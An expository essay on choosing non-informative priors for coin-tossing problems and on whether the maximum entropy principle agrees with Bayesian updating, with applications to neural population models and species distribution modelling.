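The two criteria that conflict most sharply are maximising the entropy of the sequence and maximising the information expected from one toss. Under the first prior, the tosses provide no information about the bias, while under the second, a single toss reveals it completely. Each prior maximises something that one could reasonably call ignorance. Further mathematics cannot settle which is the real one, because the criteria measure different things.

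### When every result is the same

Suppose a new procedure has caused no deaths in 100 operations. A common rule of thumb, the rule of three, gives 3/n as the 95 percent upper limit on the probability of an event that has not happened in n trials. If the true probability of death were 3/100, the probability of no deaths in 100 operations would be about e⁻³, or 0.05.

Frank Tuyl, Richard Gerlach and Kerrie Mengersen have used samples with zero events to distinguish between the candidate priors, first in *A Comparison of Bayes–Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (2008). *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009) then showed that only the uniform and Zellner priors agree with the rule of three. With zero events in 100 trials, the 95 percent upper limit on the event's probability is 0.029 under the uniform prior, 0.028 under Zellner's and only 0.019 under the Jeffreys prior. The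 Haldane prior implies that the event is impossible.

The Jeffreys limit of 0.019 is risky because an event with a true probability of 0.02 fails to occur in 100 trials 13 percent of the time. The Jeffreys limit is then too low, while the uniform limit is high enough. The priors also give different predictions. After a long series of trials with no events, the probability of no events in a second series of the same length is about 0.5 under the uniform prior and 0.71 under the Jeffreys prior.

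Tuyl and colleagues also correct the mistake of using the rule to treat three as a safe upper limit on the number of events in a future series. Under the uniform prior, after a long series without an event, the probability halves with each additional event in the next series. The chance of more than three events is then 1/16, or 6.25 percent, more than the 5 percent a 95 percent limit allows. They conclude that the uniform prior is the best of the non-informative candidates.

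Jeffreys himself, who found the Haldane prior too high near 0 and 1, preferred the remedy he had proposed with Wrinch for data of this kind. He put a lump of probability on each of the two exact values and spread the rest evenly. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) places this proposal in his discussion of Laplace's rule. If each lump is k, the probability that θ is exactly 1 after n heads in a row is

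(n+1)k / ((n+1)k + 1 − 2k),

as *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) shows. With k = 1/4, it is 2/3 after three heads, and the probability of a fourth head is 14/15. The same paper calls the construction ingenious but ad hoc. It suits Jaynes's jar of unknown compound very well. For a coin, a prior that gives probability 1/2 to a trick coin would need some explaining.

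Every conventional prior has problems when there are many possible outcomes. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, give an example with about 1,000 categories and three observations, two in one category and one in another. The Jeffreys prior adds half an observation to each category, which leaves the two observed categories with a combined probability of only 0.008. The uniform prior adds a whole observation to each, which leaves them with 0.005. Berger and colleagues looked for a single prior that would work for all the quantities in such a model. But Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, found their kind of prior inadequate when some counts are zero and saw no need to give up the uniform prior.

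### Coverage

Many statisticians judge a prior by its coverage, which is the share of repeated experiments, all with the same θ, in which the interval it produces contains θ. The coverage of 95 percent intervals should be near 95 percent for every θ.

The Jeffreys prior generally does well on this test. Berger and colleagues report that it is the only smooth prior on a single parameter for which the coverage error of one-sided intervals shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With other priors, the error usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. *Interval Estimation for Binomial Proportions Under Differential Privacy* (2025) notes that statisticians often use the Jeffreys prior for intervals. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses it as a neutral benchmark because its coverage is approximately right even for moderate n, and finds that stronger priors lose coverage.

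The 1/n result describes what happens as the data grow, so it is compatible with the poor limit after 100 trials without an event. For a true θ just above 0.019, the Jeffreys upper limit has a coverage of only about 85 percent. The corresponding low point for the uniform prior, just above 0.029, is close to 95 percent. There is therefore reason to prefer the uniform prior for work that mostly involves rare events, and the Jeffreys prior for intervals for ordinary proportions.

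### Refusing to choose one prior

In the 1990s the statistician Peter Walley concluded that no single prior should represent ignorance. His imprecise model for a coin uses every prior Beta(st, s(1−t)) with t between 0 and 1. The number s, usually 1 or 2, sets how many tosses' worth of weight each prior carries. Updating all of them on r heads in n tosses gives a range of probabilities for heads on the next toss, from r/(n+s) to (r+s)/(n+s).

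Before any tosses, the range runs from 0 to 1, which expresses ignorance more literally than 1/2 does. After three heads, it runs from 0.6 to 1 if s is 2, and from 0.75 to 1 if s is 1. The midpoints, 4/5 and 7/8, are the forecasts of the uniform and Jeffreys priors respectively. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, with s = 2, the range is 0.699–0.701. One can read the ends as betting prices. After three heads, a person with s = 2 would pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the next toss lands heads, but would not sell one for less than $1.

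The width of the range shows how much evidence a forecast is based on. But the user still has to choose s, and at a price of 80 cents the model doesn't determine whether to buy or sell. The model also shares the weakness that Skilling found in the Haldane prior. If someone occasionally misreads a toss, the priors with nearly all their weight near θ = 0 keep it there whatever the record shows, so the bottom of the range stays at 0.

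### What statisticians recommend

Berger, Bernardo and Sun, who did much to develop objective priors, write that "there is no unambiguous objectivity". They want the profession to agree on priors that perform well and contain little information in some stated sense. For a coin, that means Beta(1/2, 1/2). Bernardo writes in *Reference Analysis* that reference priors do not describe personal beliefs and serve as standards for scientific communication. If two laboratories use the same conventional prior, readers can compare their results. Tuyl would make the uniform prior the convention instead. Ghosh (2015), in the review *Objective Priors*, regards such priors as a fallback for when we cannot draw a prior from related sources or past data, and adds that the choice may not matter in very large samples.

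Others would use a conventional prior much less often. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that non-informative priors can give conflicting advice when no events have been observed, and that an upper limit chosen to be cautious can backfire in later calculations. It recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative" by putting all available information into the prior. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) tries to make this easier by asking an expert only whether a few specially constructed priors are plausible.

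Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, make the case from medicine, where treatments usually change the response rate by a few percentage points. If we give the response rates with and without a drug independent uniform priors, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. Under independent Jeffreys priors, the density of the difference is highest at zero. The paper mistakenly describes it as U-shaped and concentrated near plus and minus 1, and calls the Jeffreys prior "misinformative" for that reason. The complaint still holds, because a difference of more than 50 percentage points in either direction has a probability of 0.37 under Jeffreys priors and 0.25 under uniform ones, and hardly any drug has such an effect.

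Their remedy is to express earlier experience as a number of imaginary patients. A prior equivalent to m patients, z of whom responded, is Beta(z+1, m−z+1). This makes the uniform prior equivalent to no patients, whereas Jaynes, who counted from the Haldane prior, thought it equivalent to two observations. The amount of information in a prior therefore depends on which prior we treat as having none. The difference matters little for an ordinary coin, since Beta(50, 50) is equivalent to 98 tosses counted from the uniform prior and 100 counted from the Haldane prior.

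## Does maximising entropy agree with learning by Bayes' theorem?

Suppose one coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses and another lands heads 700 times in 1,000. Jaynes's die problem uses the average of past throws as a constraint on the next throw. Treating the coins the same way gives heads a probability of 0.7 for both. Bayes' theorem with a uniform prior on the bias θ gives 0.667 for the first coin and 0.700 for the second. After three heads in three tosses, Jaynes's method makes the next head certain, while Bayes' theorem with the same prior gives it a probability of 0.8.

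### When an average can stand in for an expectation

An observed average is a fact about past tosses, and an expected value is a feature of somebody's probabilities. The physicist Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, calculates how far apart they can be. He maximises entropy with the expected value left unknown, which leaves the multiplier λ unknown too, and then estimates λ from the data by Bayes' theorem. For a coin, λ is the log-odds of heads, ln(θ/(1−θ)). If p(λ) is the prior density for λ, its most probable value after n tosses satisfies

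expected frequency = observed frequency + (1/n) × d ln p(λ)/dλ.

Under the uniform prior on θ, the density of λ is θ(1−θ), and the derivative of its logarithm with respect to λ is 1 − 2θ. Solving the equation for θ gives (r+1)/(n+2), which is Laplace's rule again. The correction to the observed frequency r/n is −0.033 for 7 heads in 10 tosses and −0.0004 for 700 in 1,000. It is zero for every n only under the Haldane prior, which is flat in λ, so using a coin's observed frequency as a constraint amounts to adopting that prior.

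Caticha's second condition is that the average must be relevant. Anyone who knows the results of ten throws of a die also knows the average of their squares and of their cubes, and each of these would lead to a different distribution. A single toss of a coin has only two results, so the average of any function of it depends only on the frequency of heads. But for functions of several tosses, such as how often neighbouring tosses match, one must again ask which average is relevant. Jaynes had argued that one may always set the expected value equal to the sample average. Caticha calls this "doubly wrong", because the average has to be relevant and the correction has to be negligible.

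### Friedman and Shimony's argument

In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued that maximum entropy conflicts with probability theory even when the expected value is exact. They used the rule that today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities we might hold after some news, weighted by how likely each piece of news is. For example, if we take a coin from the drawer with one fair and one two-headed coin, the probability that it is fair is 1/2. Tossing heads, which has probability 3/4, would change this to 1/3, and tossing tails, which has probability 1/4, would change it to 1. The weighted average is 1/2.

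Now take a die about which we know only that it has six faces. Each face has probability 1/6, so a three or a four has probability 1/3. Suppose we will learn the expected number of spots. Whatever it turns out to be, maximising entropy makes the probabilities of the faces proportional to 1, r, r², r³, r⁴ and r⁵ for some r, and the probability of a three or a four becomes

(r² + r³) / (1 + r + r² + r³ + r⁴ + r⁵) = 1 / (r² + 1 + 1/r²).

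The sum r² + 1/r² is 2 when r = 1 and greater for any other r. The probability of a three or a four is therefore 1/3 if the expected number is 3.5, and lower otherwise. For example, it is 0.28 if the expected number is 4.5 and 0.21 if it is 5. The average of this probability over the expected numbers we might learn can equal 1/3 only if we are certain in advance that we will learn 3.5, although we were supposed to know nothing about the die.

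The 1971 proof assumed that one of the possible values equals the mean, which excludes an ordinary die because no face has 3.5 spots. Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, removed this assumption. As a function of x, the maximum-entropy probability e^(λx)/Z curves upwards unless λ is zero, and an average of such curves also curves upwards. Such a curve cannot have the same height at three points, so it cannot give 1/6 to all six faces.

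A single toss of a coin has only two possible results, so the argument does not apply. If we may learn that the probability of heads is p, the rule requires only that our expectation of p is now 1/2. Two tosses are enough to bring the conflict back. With no information, each of the four sequences has probability 1/4. If we learn that the expected frequency of heads is θ, maximising entropy gives two heads probability θ², as we saw earlier. The rule then makes two demands:

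- the average of θ must be 1/2, because heads has probability 1/2 on the first toss;
- the average of θ² must be 1/4, because two heads have probability 1/4.

The variance of θ is therefore 1/4 − (1/2)² = 0, so we must be certain that θ is 1/2. This gives us the uniform prior on sequences again, under which past outcomes don't change our predictions.

Someone who ignores the rule can lose money for certain. Suppose they know that a reliable report tomorrow will tell them the expected frequency of heads is either 0.3 or 0.7. Today they maximise entropy without a constraint, so they think the two tosses will match with probability 1/2, and they sell a ticket that pays $1 on a match for 50 cents. Tomorrow their probability of a match will be 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58 whichever figure they read, so they will be willing to buy the ticket back for 58 cents, a loss of 8 cents.

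Starting from the uniform prior on the bias does not help if the news is about the expected bias. In the earlier example, where we learned that the expected bias was 0.3, the maximum-entropy density became a truncated exponential. Its height at θ = 1/2 is 0.755, compared with 1 for the uniform prior. Any expected bias other than 1/2 gives a height below 1 there, so we would again have to be certain that the news will be 1/2.

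### Replies to the argument

The first defence came from Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*. For a system with seven states, they observed that learning that the expected value is 4 leads to the same distribution as having no reason to favour any state, and they considered the two statements equivalent. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, answered that the statements are equivalent only if one already accepts the principle in dispute, since having information that fixes the expected value at 4 is different from having no information. He added that the difficulty is visible in Tribus and Motroni's own graph, where the probability of the middle state never rises above 1/7.

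Gage and Hestenes argued that the background information already implies an expected value, so certainty about it is harmless. Friedman replied that an equal distribution gives our present expectation, and that we should hardly be certain of keeping it. He also considered a weaker reading, in which the evidence only restricts the expected value to a range. Maximising entropy then selects the permitted value closest to the middle, so the middle state still cannot gain probability. He also rejected an appeal to the law of large numbers, which would make the average of a long series of trials almost certain to be near the middle. That law requires independent trials, and for somebody ignorant of the system the trials are not independent, because if a very long run of results favours some of the states, we should expect later results to favour them too.

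The physicist Arthur Hobson accepted the conclusion and argued that it was reasonable, because a prediction with probability one is only the best prediction from the given information and can turn out wrong if that information is incomplete. Shimony replied that almost every position of a die's centre of mass away from the exact centre favours some faces over others. Certainty that the long-run average is 3.5 therefore gives zero probability to nearly all the possible positions, which is a strange way to express ignorance about where the centre of mass is. Shimony also noted that Hobson's theorem makes the trials independent when the information does not mention any link between them, which is different from denying a link. He added that, of the measures Carnap studied, only the one Carnap rejected yields this independence.

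Jaynes replied in a 1978 survey, *Where Do We Stand on Maximum Entropy?*, that a statement about an expected value describes a probability distribution and is not an event, so nobody can condition on it or give it a probability. In his view, an observed frequency is an event in the space of sequences, so we can condition on it by Bayes' theorem, but it is not a constraint on the distribution for a single trial. This reply blocks the step in which Friedman and Shimony average over possible news. However, it is hard to reconcile with the die problem, where Jaynes used an observed average as a constraint. It also does not protect the person with the ticket, because reading a report tomorrow is an event, and they can foresee what they will believe afterwards.

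Caticha's diagnosis seems better to me. He considers a three-faced die and a reasoner who doesn't know the expected number of spots and so averages over it. If every expected number from 1 to 3 is equally probable, the two has probability 0.236 and the other faces have 0.382 each. The reasoner began in complete ignorance and now believes that the die is biased against the two. Caticha says the mistake is singling out the number of spots. If we relabel the faces 2, 3 and 1, the same reasoning makes the die biased against a different face. Someone who knows nothing has no grounds for choosing either labelling and should stay with 1/3 for each face. Someone who knows that the average number of spots matters for this die, but not its value, should average over it, and for them the result is not paradoxical.

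The tosses of a coin share one bias θ, so we know that the expected frequency of heads matters, but we do not know its value. Averaging over the possible values leads back to de Finetti's formula, where maximum entropy supplies the form of the mixture but not the prior on θ.

### Conditioning on a long sequence

The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed in 1985 to turn information about an expected value into an event, so that Bayes' theorem can apply. Yu (2025), in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space*, explains the method with a die whose expected number of spots is 5. We list all sequences of N throws, give them equal probability, and keep only those whose average is close to 5. As N grows, the proportions of faces 1 to 6 in the remaining sequences approach 0.021, 0.039, 0.072, 0.136, 0.255 and 0.478, which is the distribution that maximises entropy for that expected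 number.

Skyrms's construction gives the constraint a Bayesian meaning. Suppose all sequences of 1,000 tosses are equally probable and we learn that 700 of the tosses were heads. The probability that the first toss was heads is now 0.7, and the probability that the first two were both heads is 0.4898, very close to 0.7². But if we extend the same prior to the 1,001st toss, its probability of heads is still 1/2. Maximising entropy with a constraint of 0.7 therefore agrees with conditioning about a toss drawn from the record, but not about the next one.

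Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher and statistician, objected in 1986 that Skyrms's space is an example of what Friedman and Shimony had found. Almost all the long sequences have an average close to 3.5, so the extension works only by making that average practically certain before we learn anything. Yu replies that an event with probability zero can still happen in an infinite space, so a reasoner who observes an average of 5 can condition on it. Any way of extending the space also implies some prior on future evidence. Yu mentions an alternative extension that gives equal weight to each possible probability distribution over the faces, instead of to each sequence. The two extensions correspond to our two priors for the coin, the uniform prior on sequences and the uniform prior on the bias.

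Yu concludes that concentrating the prior on a single value is not qualitatively worse than any other restriction. I don't find this convincing for a coin. Under the uniform prior on sequences, exactly 700 heads in 1,000 tosses has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻³⁸, while under the uniform prior on the bias it has a probability of 1/1,001. Someone who initially gives the second prior a probability of one in a million, and the first the rest, will be almost sure of the second after seeing 700 heads. Other restrictions can also be much looser, as Yu's example of an arbitrary rule shows. For an expected value of 4.3, the rule gives probability 0.7 to a four and 0.3 to a five. It agrees with equal probabilities for the six faces if, for instance, we think the expected value is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. Maximum entropy agrees with them only if we are certain that the expected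 value is 3.5.

### Judy Benjamin

Van Fraassen published a related problem in 1981, based on the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy, a soldier on manoeuvres, is lost in an area that is half Blue territory and half Red. Each half is divided equally into a Headquarters area and a Second Company area, so she gives each quarter of the map a probability of 1/4. A duty officer then tells her by radio that he doesn't know which territory she is in, but that if she is in Red territory, she has a 3/4 probability of being in the Headquarters area.

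Most people think that this should leave the probability of Red territory at 1/2. Maximising entropy lowers it. If q is the probability of Red, Shannon's condition on stages gives the entropy of her position as

H = h(q) + 0.811q + 1 × (1 − q),

where h(q) is the entropy of the choice between Red and Blue, 0.811 bits is the entropy of a 3-to-1 split and 1 bit is that of an even split. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1−q)/q = 2^(1−0.811) = 1.14, so q = 0.467. Judy knows less about where she would be in Blue territory, so putting more probability there increases the total uncertainty.

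We can restate the problem with two tosses of a coin, where heads on the first toss stands for Red and heads on the second for Headquarters. The table shows the result of learning the probability that the second toss lands heads given that the first did.

| Second toss heads, given that the first is heads | First toss heads, entropy maximised |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 0.75 | 0.467 |
| 0.9 | 0.409 |
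| 1 | 0.333 |

In the last row, maximum entropy agrees with Bayes' theorem if we have learned that heads followed by tails will not occur, because that leaves three equally probable sequences. But the table has the same defect as the die example, because no value in the first column raises the probability of heads on the first toss, and every value but 0.5 lowers it. Someone who expected such a message would have to either be sure that the value would be 0.5 or reduce that probability before receiving the message.

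According to Yu, the philosopher Anubav Vasudevan defended the maximum-entropy answer in 2020 with an extended space like Skyrms's. We can picture 1,000 soldiers, each equally likely to be in any quarter. If we learn that the soldiers in Red territory happened to split 3 to 1, the most probable number there is about 467, since a lopsided split is less surprising in a smaller group. The calculation is correct, but this is an unusual reading of the radio message. If the officer knows how a patrol would move inside Red territory but nothing about Judy's position, he would send the same message whether she is in Red or Blue, and Bayes' theorem leaves the probability at 1/2. The answer therefore depends on how likely the message was in each case, as well as on the message itself.

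### Relative entropy and Bayes' theorem

So far the reasoner has started with equal probabilities. When the prior q is uneven, the corresponding rule is to choose the distribution p that meets the constraint and changes the prior as little as possible, as measured by the relative entropy Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ). With an even prior, this is the same as maximising entropy.

If the constraint is that an event D occurred, the rule reproduces Bayes' theorem. The constraint says that the cases in D have total probability 1, so pᵢ is zero outside D. Let Q be the prior probability of D, the sum of qᵢ over its cases. For each case in D we can write qᵢ as Q × (qᵢ/Q), and so

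Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) = Σ pᵢ ln[pᵢ/(qᵢ/Q)] − ln Q.

The last term does not depend on p. The numbers qᵢ/Q for the cases in D add up to 1, so the sum on the right is a relative entropy. By Gibbs's inequality it is never negative, and it is zero only if pᵢ = qᵢ/Q for every case in D, which is the posterior from Bayes' theorem. The smallest possible relative entropy is −ln Q, the surprise of the event.

To apply this to a coin, we must make each case a combination of a hypothesis about the coin and a result. In the drawer with a fair and a two-headed coin, the cases are fair and heads (1/4), fair and tails (1/4), and two-headed and heads (1/2). If the toss lands heads, the second case drops out and the other two keep their ratio, which gives 1/3 for the fair coin and 2/3 for the two-headed one, as we found at the start.

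The answer changes if we learn an average instead of an event. Starting from the uniform prior on the bias θ, one head gives the posterior density 2θ, whose mean is 2/3. If we are told only that mean, and minimise entropy relative to the uniform prior subject to it, we get a different density.

| | After observing one head | After learning that the expected bias is 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Density at θ = 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
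| Density at θ = 1/2 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Heads on the next toss | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Heads on the toss after that, if the next is heads | 0.750 | 0.767 |

The two methods conflict here only because they use different information: observing a head rules out a two-tailed coin, which knowing only the mean does not. Caticha therefore treats Bayes' theorem as a special case of minimising relative entropy. This settles the opening puzzle for observed tosses, since the constraint should be the tosses themselves. For 7 heads in 10 tosses and a uniform prior on the bias, minimising relative entropy then gives a probability of 0.667 for heads on the next toss.

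### Maximum entropy as an approximation

An observed average did serve well as a constraint in some cases, such as the die thrown 10,000 times. *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus* (Porta Mana, 2017) derives these cases from ordinary Bayesian updating, assuming that the throws are exchangeable and using a particular prior on the long-run frequencies of the faces. For a coin, this prior is close to a density proportional to exp{L h(θ)}, where h is the entropy of one toss in nats. The same density appeared earlier when we maximised the entropy of the bias and the planned tosses together, but here L is a fixed number that measures how strongly we expect an even split. With L = 50, the prior carries about as much weight as 50 imaginary tosses split evenly between heads and tails.

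| Observed tosses | Frequency as a constraint | Bayes' theorem with L = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.7 | 0.53 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.691 |
| 70,000 heads in 100,000 | 0.7 | 0.700 |

For a coin, the two columns agree after enough tosses, whatever the value of L, because the frequency of heads also fixes the frequency of tails. For a die, many sets of frequencies give an average of 4.5 spots, so the forecast still depends on the prior. Porta Mana shows that the forecast approaches the maximum-entropy distribution if L is large and the number of throws is much larger than both L and the number of possible results. If L is much larger than the number of throws, the data have almost no effect.

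The approximation can be poor when there are few throws. Suppose two throws of a die average 5. Neither can have been a one, two or three, but the maximum-entropy distribution with mean 5 gives those faces a total probability of 0.13. It also gives a probability of 0.73 to a five or a six on the third throw. Porta Mana would still give each face about 1/6, and with L = 50 his model nearly does. The model's forecast can even have more entropy than the maximum-entropy distribution, because its expected value need not equal the average of so few throws.

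He also distinguishes forecasting the next throw from guessing a throw already in the record. As with Skyrms's sequences, symmetry is enough for guessing a recorded throw, but forecasting requires an assumption about how past throws bear on future ones. Many derivations of maximum entropy are presented without specifying which task they apply to.

A Bayesian can also reach the maximum-entropy form by assuming that the average contains everything in the record that is relevant to the next throw. Porta Mana prefers the exchangeable model because this assumption is so strong. A reasoner who makes it must ignore any later report of the average of the squares from the same throws. For a coin, the two models have the same form because the frequency of heads contains everything relevant in an exchangeable record.

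The result does not single out Shannon's entropy. If the prior on the frequencies qᵢ is proportional to the product of qᵢ^L, the forecast for a long record approaches the distribution that maximises Σ ln qᵢ. For the die that averages 4.5, this gives probabilities of 0.39 for a six and 0.071 for a one, compared with 0.347 and 0.054 under maximum entropy. Porta Mana therefore declines to call his result a derivation, and thinks it shows that maximum entropy "is not a principle at all". One could choose the prior by information-theoretic arguments, but they would not determine L and might lead to an endless regress of priors for priors.

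### Objective Bayesianism

Some philosophers keep the principle and deny that all learning goes through Bayes' theorem. *Objective Bayesianism and the maximum entropy principle* (Landes and Williamson, 2013) presents objective Bayesianism as three norms: degrees of belief should be probabilities, fit the evidence about physical chances, and otherwise be as even as possible among the basic possibilities. The paper derives all three from the aim of minimising the worst-case expected loss, which extends the penalty game described earlier to beliefs that need not be probabilities at the outset. This leads to a family of entropies. Landes and Williamson suggest that Shannon's is the right one because its recommendations do not depend on the language in which we express the possibilities.

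In later work, Landes, Rafiee Rad and Williamson (2022) extend the principle to logic. In *Determining Maximal Entropy Functions for Objective Bayesian Inductive Logic*, they say that premises support a conclusion if it holds for every probability function with maximal entropy among those that satisfy the premises. An endless sequence of tosses has infinite entropy, so they define "maximal" by comparing the entropies of probability functions over longer and longer finite parts of the sequence. There may then be no unique maximum, as Williamson (2024) explains in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, but for a coin with no premises the unique maximum is the uniform prior on sequences.

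Williamson presents this logic as an improvement on Carnap's, although it starts from the measure that Carnap rejected because it does not allow learning from experience. In Williamson's logic, learning comes from the second norm. Evidence about the coin changes which chances of heads are admissible, and we then choose the one closest to 1/2, without conditioning the old prior on the tosses. One way to find the admissible chances is to compute a 95 percent confidence interval. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.73, so the probability of heads becomes about 0.67. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, it runs from about 0.4 to 0.9, which includes 1/2, so the probability stays at 1/2.

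This avoids Friedman and Shimony's conflict because it doesn't require today's probabilities to be an average of tomorrow's. For the same reason, the seller of the ticket on matching tosses can still be certain to lose 8 cents. The forecast also depends on the confidence level. With a 99 percent interval, 700 heads in 1,000 tosses give heads a probability of 0.66.

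## What is the principle used for, and how well does it work?

Most people who use maximum entropy today know some averages from a large body of data and want a probability for every combination of results, rather than a prior for a coin. Jaynes wrote in 1968 that in several years of routine use in physics and engineering, he had not yet found a discrete problem where the principle failed to give a useful and reasonable answer, but biologists have since found such problems.

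### Neurons as coins

In a short window of time a nerve cell either fires or stays silent, so a group of N cells is like N coins tossed at once, each with its own bias and some connection to the others. A full description of ten cells needs the probabilities of 1,024 patterns. Experimenters can more easily measure how often each cell fires and how often each pair fires together, which for ten cells comes to 55 numbers. Let xᵢ be 1 if cell i fires and 0 if it does not. By the general solution, the maximum-entropy distribution with these averages is

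P(x₁, …, x_N) = (1/Z) exp{Σᵢ hᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ}.

The number hᵢ sets how readily cell i fires when the others are silent, and Jᵢⱼ sets how strongly firing in cell i or j raises or lowers the other's chance of firing. Physicists call this model the Ising model and use it for magnets, whose atoms can point up or down. Our earlier example, which fixed the probability that any two tosses agree, was a simple case in which every pair had the same J.

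Suppose each of three cells fires in 10 percent of time windows, and each pair fires together in 2 percent, twice as often as independent cells would. The probability that all three fire together could then be anything from 0 to 0.02. The Ising model gives 0.0064, compared with 0.001 for independent cells. Recordings can contradict this prediction because the model uses no information about triples.

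For *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (2006), Schneidman, Berry and colleagues recorded 40 cells in a salamander's retina for about an hour while exposing it to films of natural scenes. Pairs of cells were only weakly correlated, with 90 percent of the correlation coefficients between −0.02 and 0.1. Maximising entropy given only the firing rates makes the cells independent. Ten of the 40 should then fire in the same 20-millisecond window about once every three weeks, but this happened several times a minute.

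Adding the pairwise correlations corrected most of the error. In 250 groups of ten cells, the Ising model accounted for about 90 percent of the reduction in entropy caused by the real correlations, and it predicted the rates of common patterns to within 10 percent.

The pairwise model's success with the salamander groups is less impressive than it looks. *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems* (Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham, 2008) showed that such a model will almost always fit a group that produces well under one spike per window, because three cells then rarely fire together. The salamander groups averaged 0.35 spikes per window, and independent cells with that average would produce three or more spikes in only about one window in 180. As the number of cells, N, grows, the share of the correlation that the model misses rises at first in proportion to N − 2.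 Learning about large groups requires many more than about 29 cells here, which is one divided by the average firing probability. Narrower windows also make the model look better, but neighbouring windows then depend on one another, which the model ignores.

Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues (2021), in *Successes and failures of simple statistical physics models*, tested maximum entropy models on groups of 100 cells from recordings of 1,485 cells in a mouse's hippocampus. They compared cells packed into a circle of radius 0.07 mm with cells scattered over a circle of radius 0.22 mm, chosen to have similar firing rates and pairwise correlations. For the packed groups, all six predictions they checked agreed with the recordings within measurement error, including the correlations among about 160,000 triples. For the scattered groups, the model was wrong about how often more than three cells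 fire at once. The result held in thirty such comparisons across three mice.

Meshulam and colleagues suggest that a group of cells within a tight circle comes closer to being a complete network. That seems plausible, because a cell outside the group can make several cells inside it fire together in ways that no set of pairwise links reproduces.

Using too few constraints can also make a model predict patterns that the data do not have. Di Carlo, Mignacco and colleagues (2025), in *Extended mean-field theories for networks of real neurons*, matched only the mean and variance of a population's total activity. The resulting model predicted that the activity would cluster around two levels, which real activity does not do, much as fixing how often two tosses agree made long sequences cluster around two biases. Di Carlo and colleagues removed the false peaks by fixing each cell's average activity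 and the whole distribution of a weighted sum of the activity. A model constrained to match a distribution will almost certainly reproduce it, so the new model still needs testing on quantities that were not used as constraints.

Morales, Marchal and Shimazaki (2026), in *Curved geometry of collective neural activity across the mouse brain*, compared the Ising model with recordings from 39 brain regions, using 2,271 groups of 30 cells. In 87 percent of the groups, three cells fired together less often overall than the model predicted, and the shortfall was statistically significant in 61 percent. The typical group showed this shortfall in 37 of the 39 regions with 20-millisecond windows but in only 16 with 5-millisecond windows, as we would expect from Roudi and colleagues' argument.

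Morales and colleagues replaced Shannon's entropy with Rényi's rather than adding a constraint, and they estimated the extra parameter from the recordings. In the five regions they examined closely, the new model described ordinary levels of activity better, but in two of them it underestimated how often the highest levels occurred.

*Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026), a review, concludes that pairwise models fail systematically as populations grow, and that whether a more complex model is justified depends on which observations it needs to reproduce. *Maximum entropy models of neuronal populations at and off criticality* (2025) tests Ising models extended with a constraint on the population as a whole, and finds that they predict strong triple correlations well and very weak ones less well.

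The principle also doesn't determine which averages to use. A group of 100 cells has 4,950 pairwise correlations, too many to estimate accurately from a short recording. *Minimax entropy* (2025) recommends the set of correlations whose maximum-entropy model has the *lowest* entropy, because those correlations remove the most uncertainty. A tree that connects all 100 cells needs only 99 correlations, and the paper finds that such sparse sets can contain a large amount of the information.

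### Where a species lives

Ecologists use the principle to map where species live. Records from museums and amateur naturalists show where people have seen a species, but seldom where it is absent. In *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Species Distribution Modeling*, Phillips, Dudík and Schapire (2004) divided the map into cells and treated each sighting as a draw from an unknown distribution over them. They constrained the distribution to match the average rainfall, temperature, elevation and similar quantities at the sighting locations. Of all the distributions that met these constraints, they chose the one closest to uniform over the map.

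Suppose forest covers 10 percent of a map and 9 of 30 sightings are in forest. If the constraint must match the sightings exactly, forest gets a probability of 0.3, and each forest cell is about 3.9 times as probable as a cell elsewhere. But the true share may not be exactly 0.3, so Phillips and colleagues allow a margin proportional to the standard error, which here is 0.084. If the margin is one standard error, forest can have any probability from 0.216 to 0.384, and maximising entropy selects 0.216, the value closest to forest's share of the map. A forest cell is then about 2.5 times as probable as another. The margin is a practical answer to Caticha's objection to treating an observed average as an expected value.

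Ecologists judge models of where a species lives by how often they give a higher score to a site where the species occurs than to a comparison site. This figure, called the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. In tests on 12 North American birds, the best version of the maximum entropy method averaged 0.919, against 0.862 for GARP, a widely used program at the time. But the test sightings came from the same survey as the training data, so they shared any biases in how that survey was done.

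*Predictive performance of presence-only species distribution models* (Valavi, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues, 2022) compared 21 approaches on 225 species from six regions, testing them against separate surveys that also recorded absences. Three versions of the maximum-entropy method, called MaxEnt after its software, were among the six best. MaxEnt may have had an advantage, because its developers had chosen its default settings years earlier by checking them against the same test data.

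MaxEnt performed well but not best on a larger, newer test. Arens, van Tiel and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, trained models of 5,771 plant species on worldwide records and tested them on vegetation surveys. MaxEnt's average AUC was 0.845, compared with 0.859 for random forests (which combine many decision trees), 0.858 for the best neural network and 0.840 for a simple regression model.

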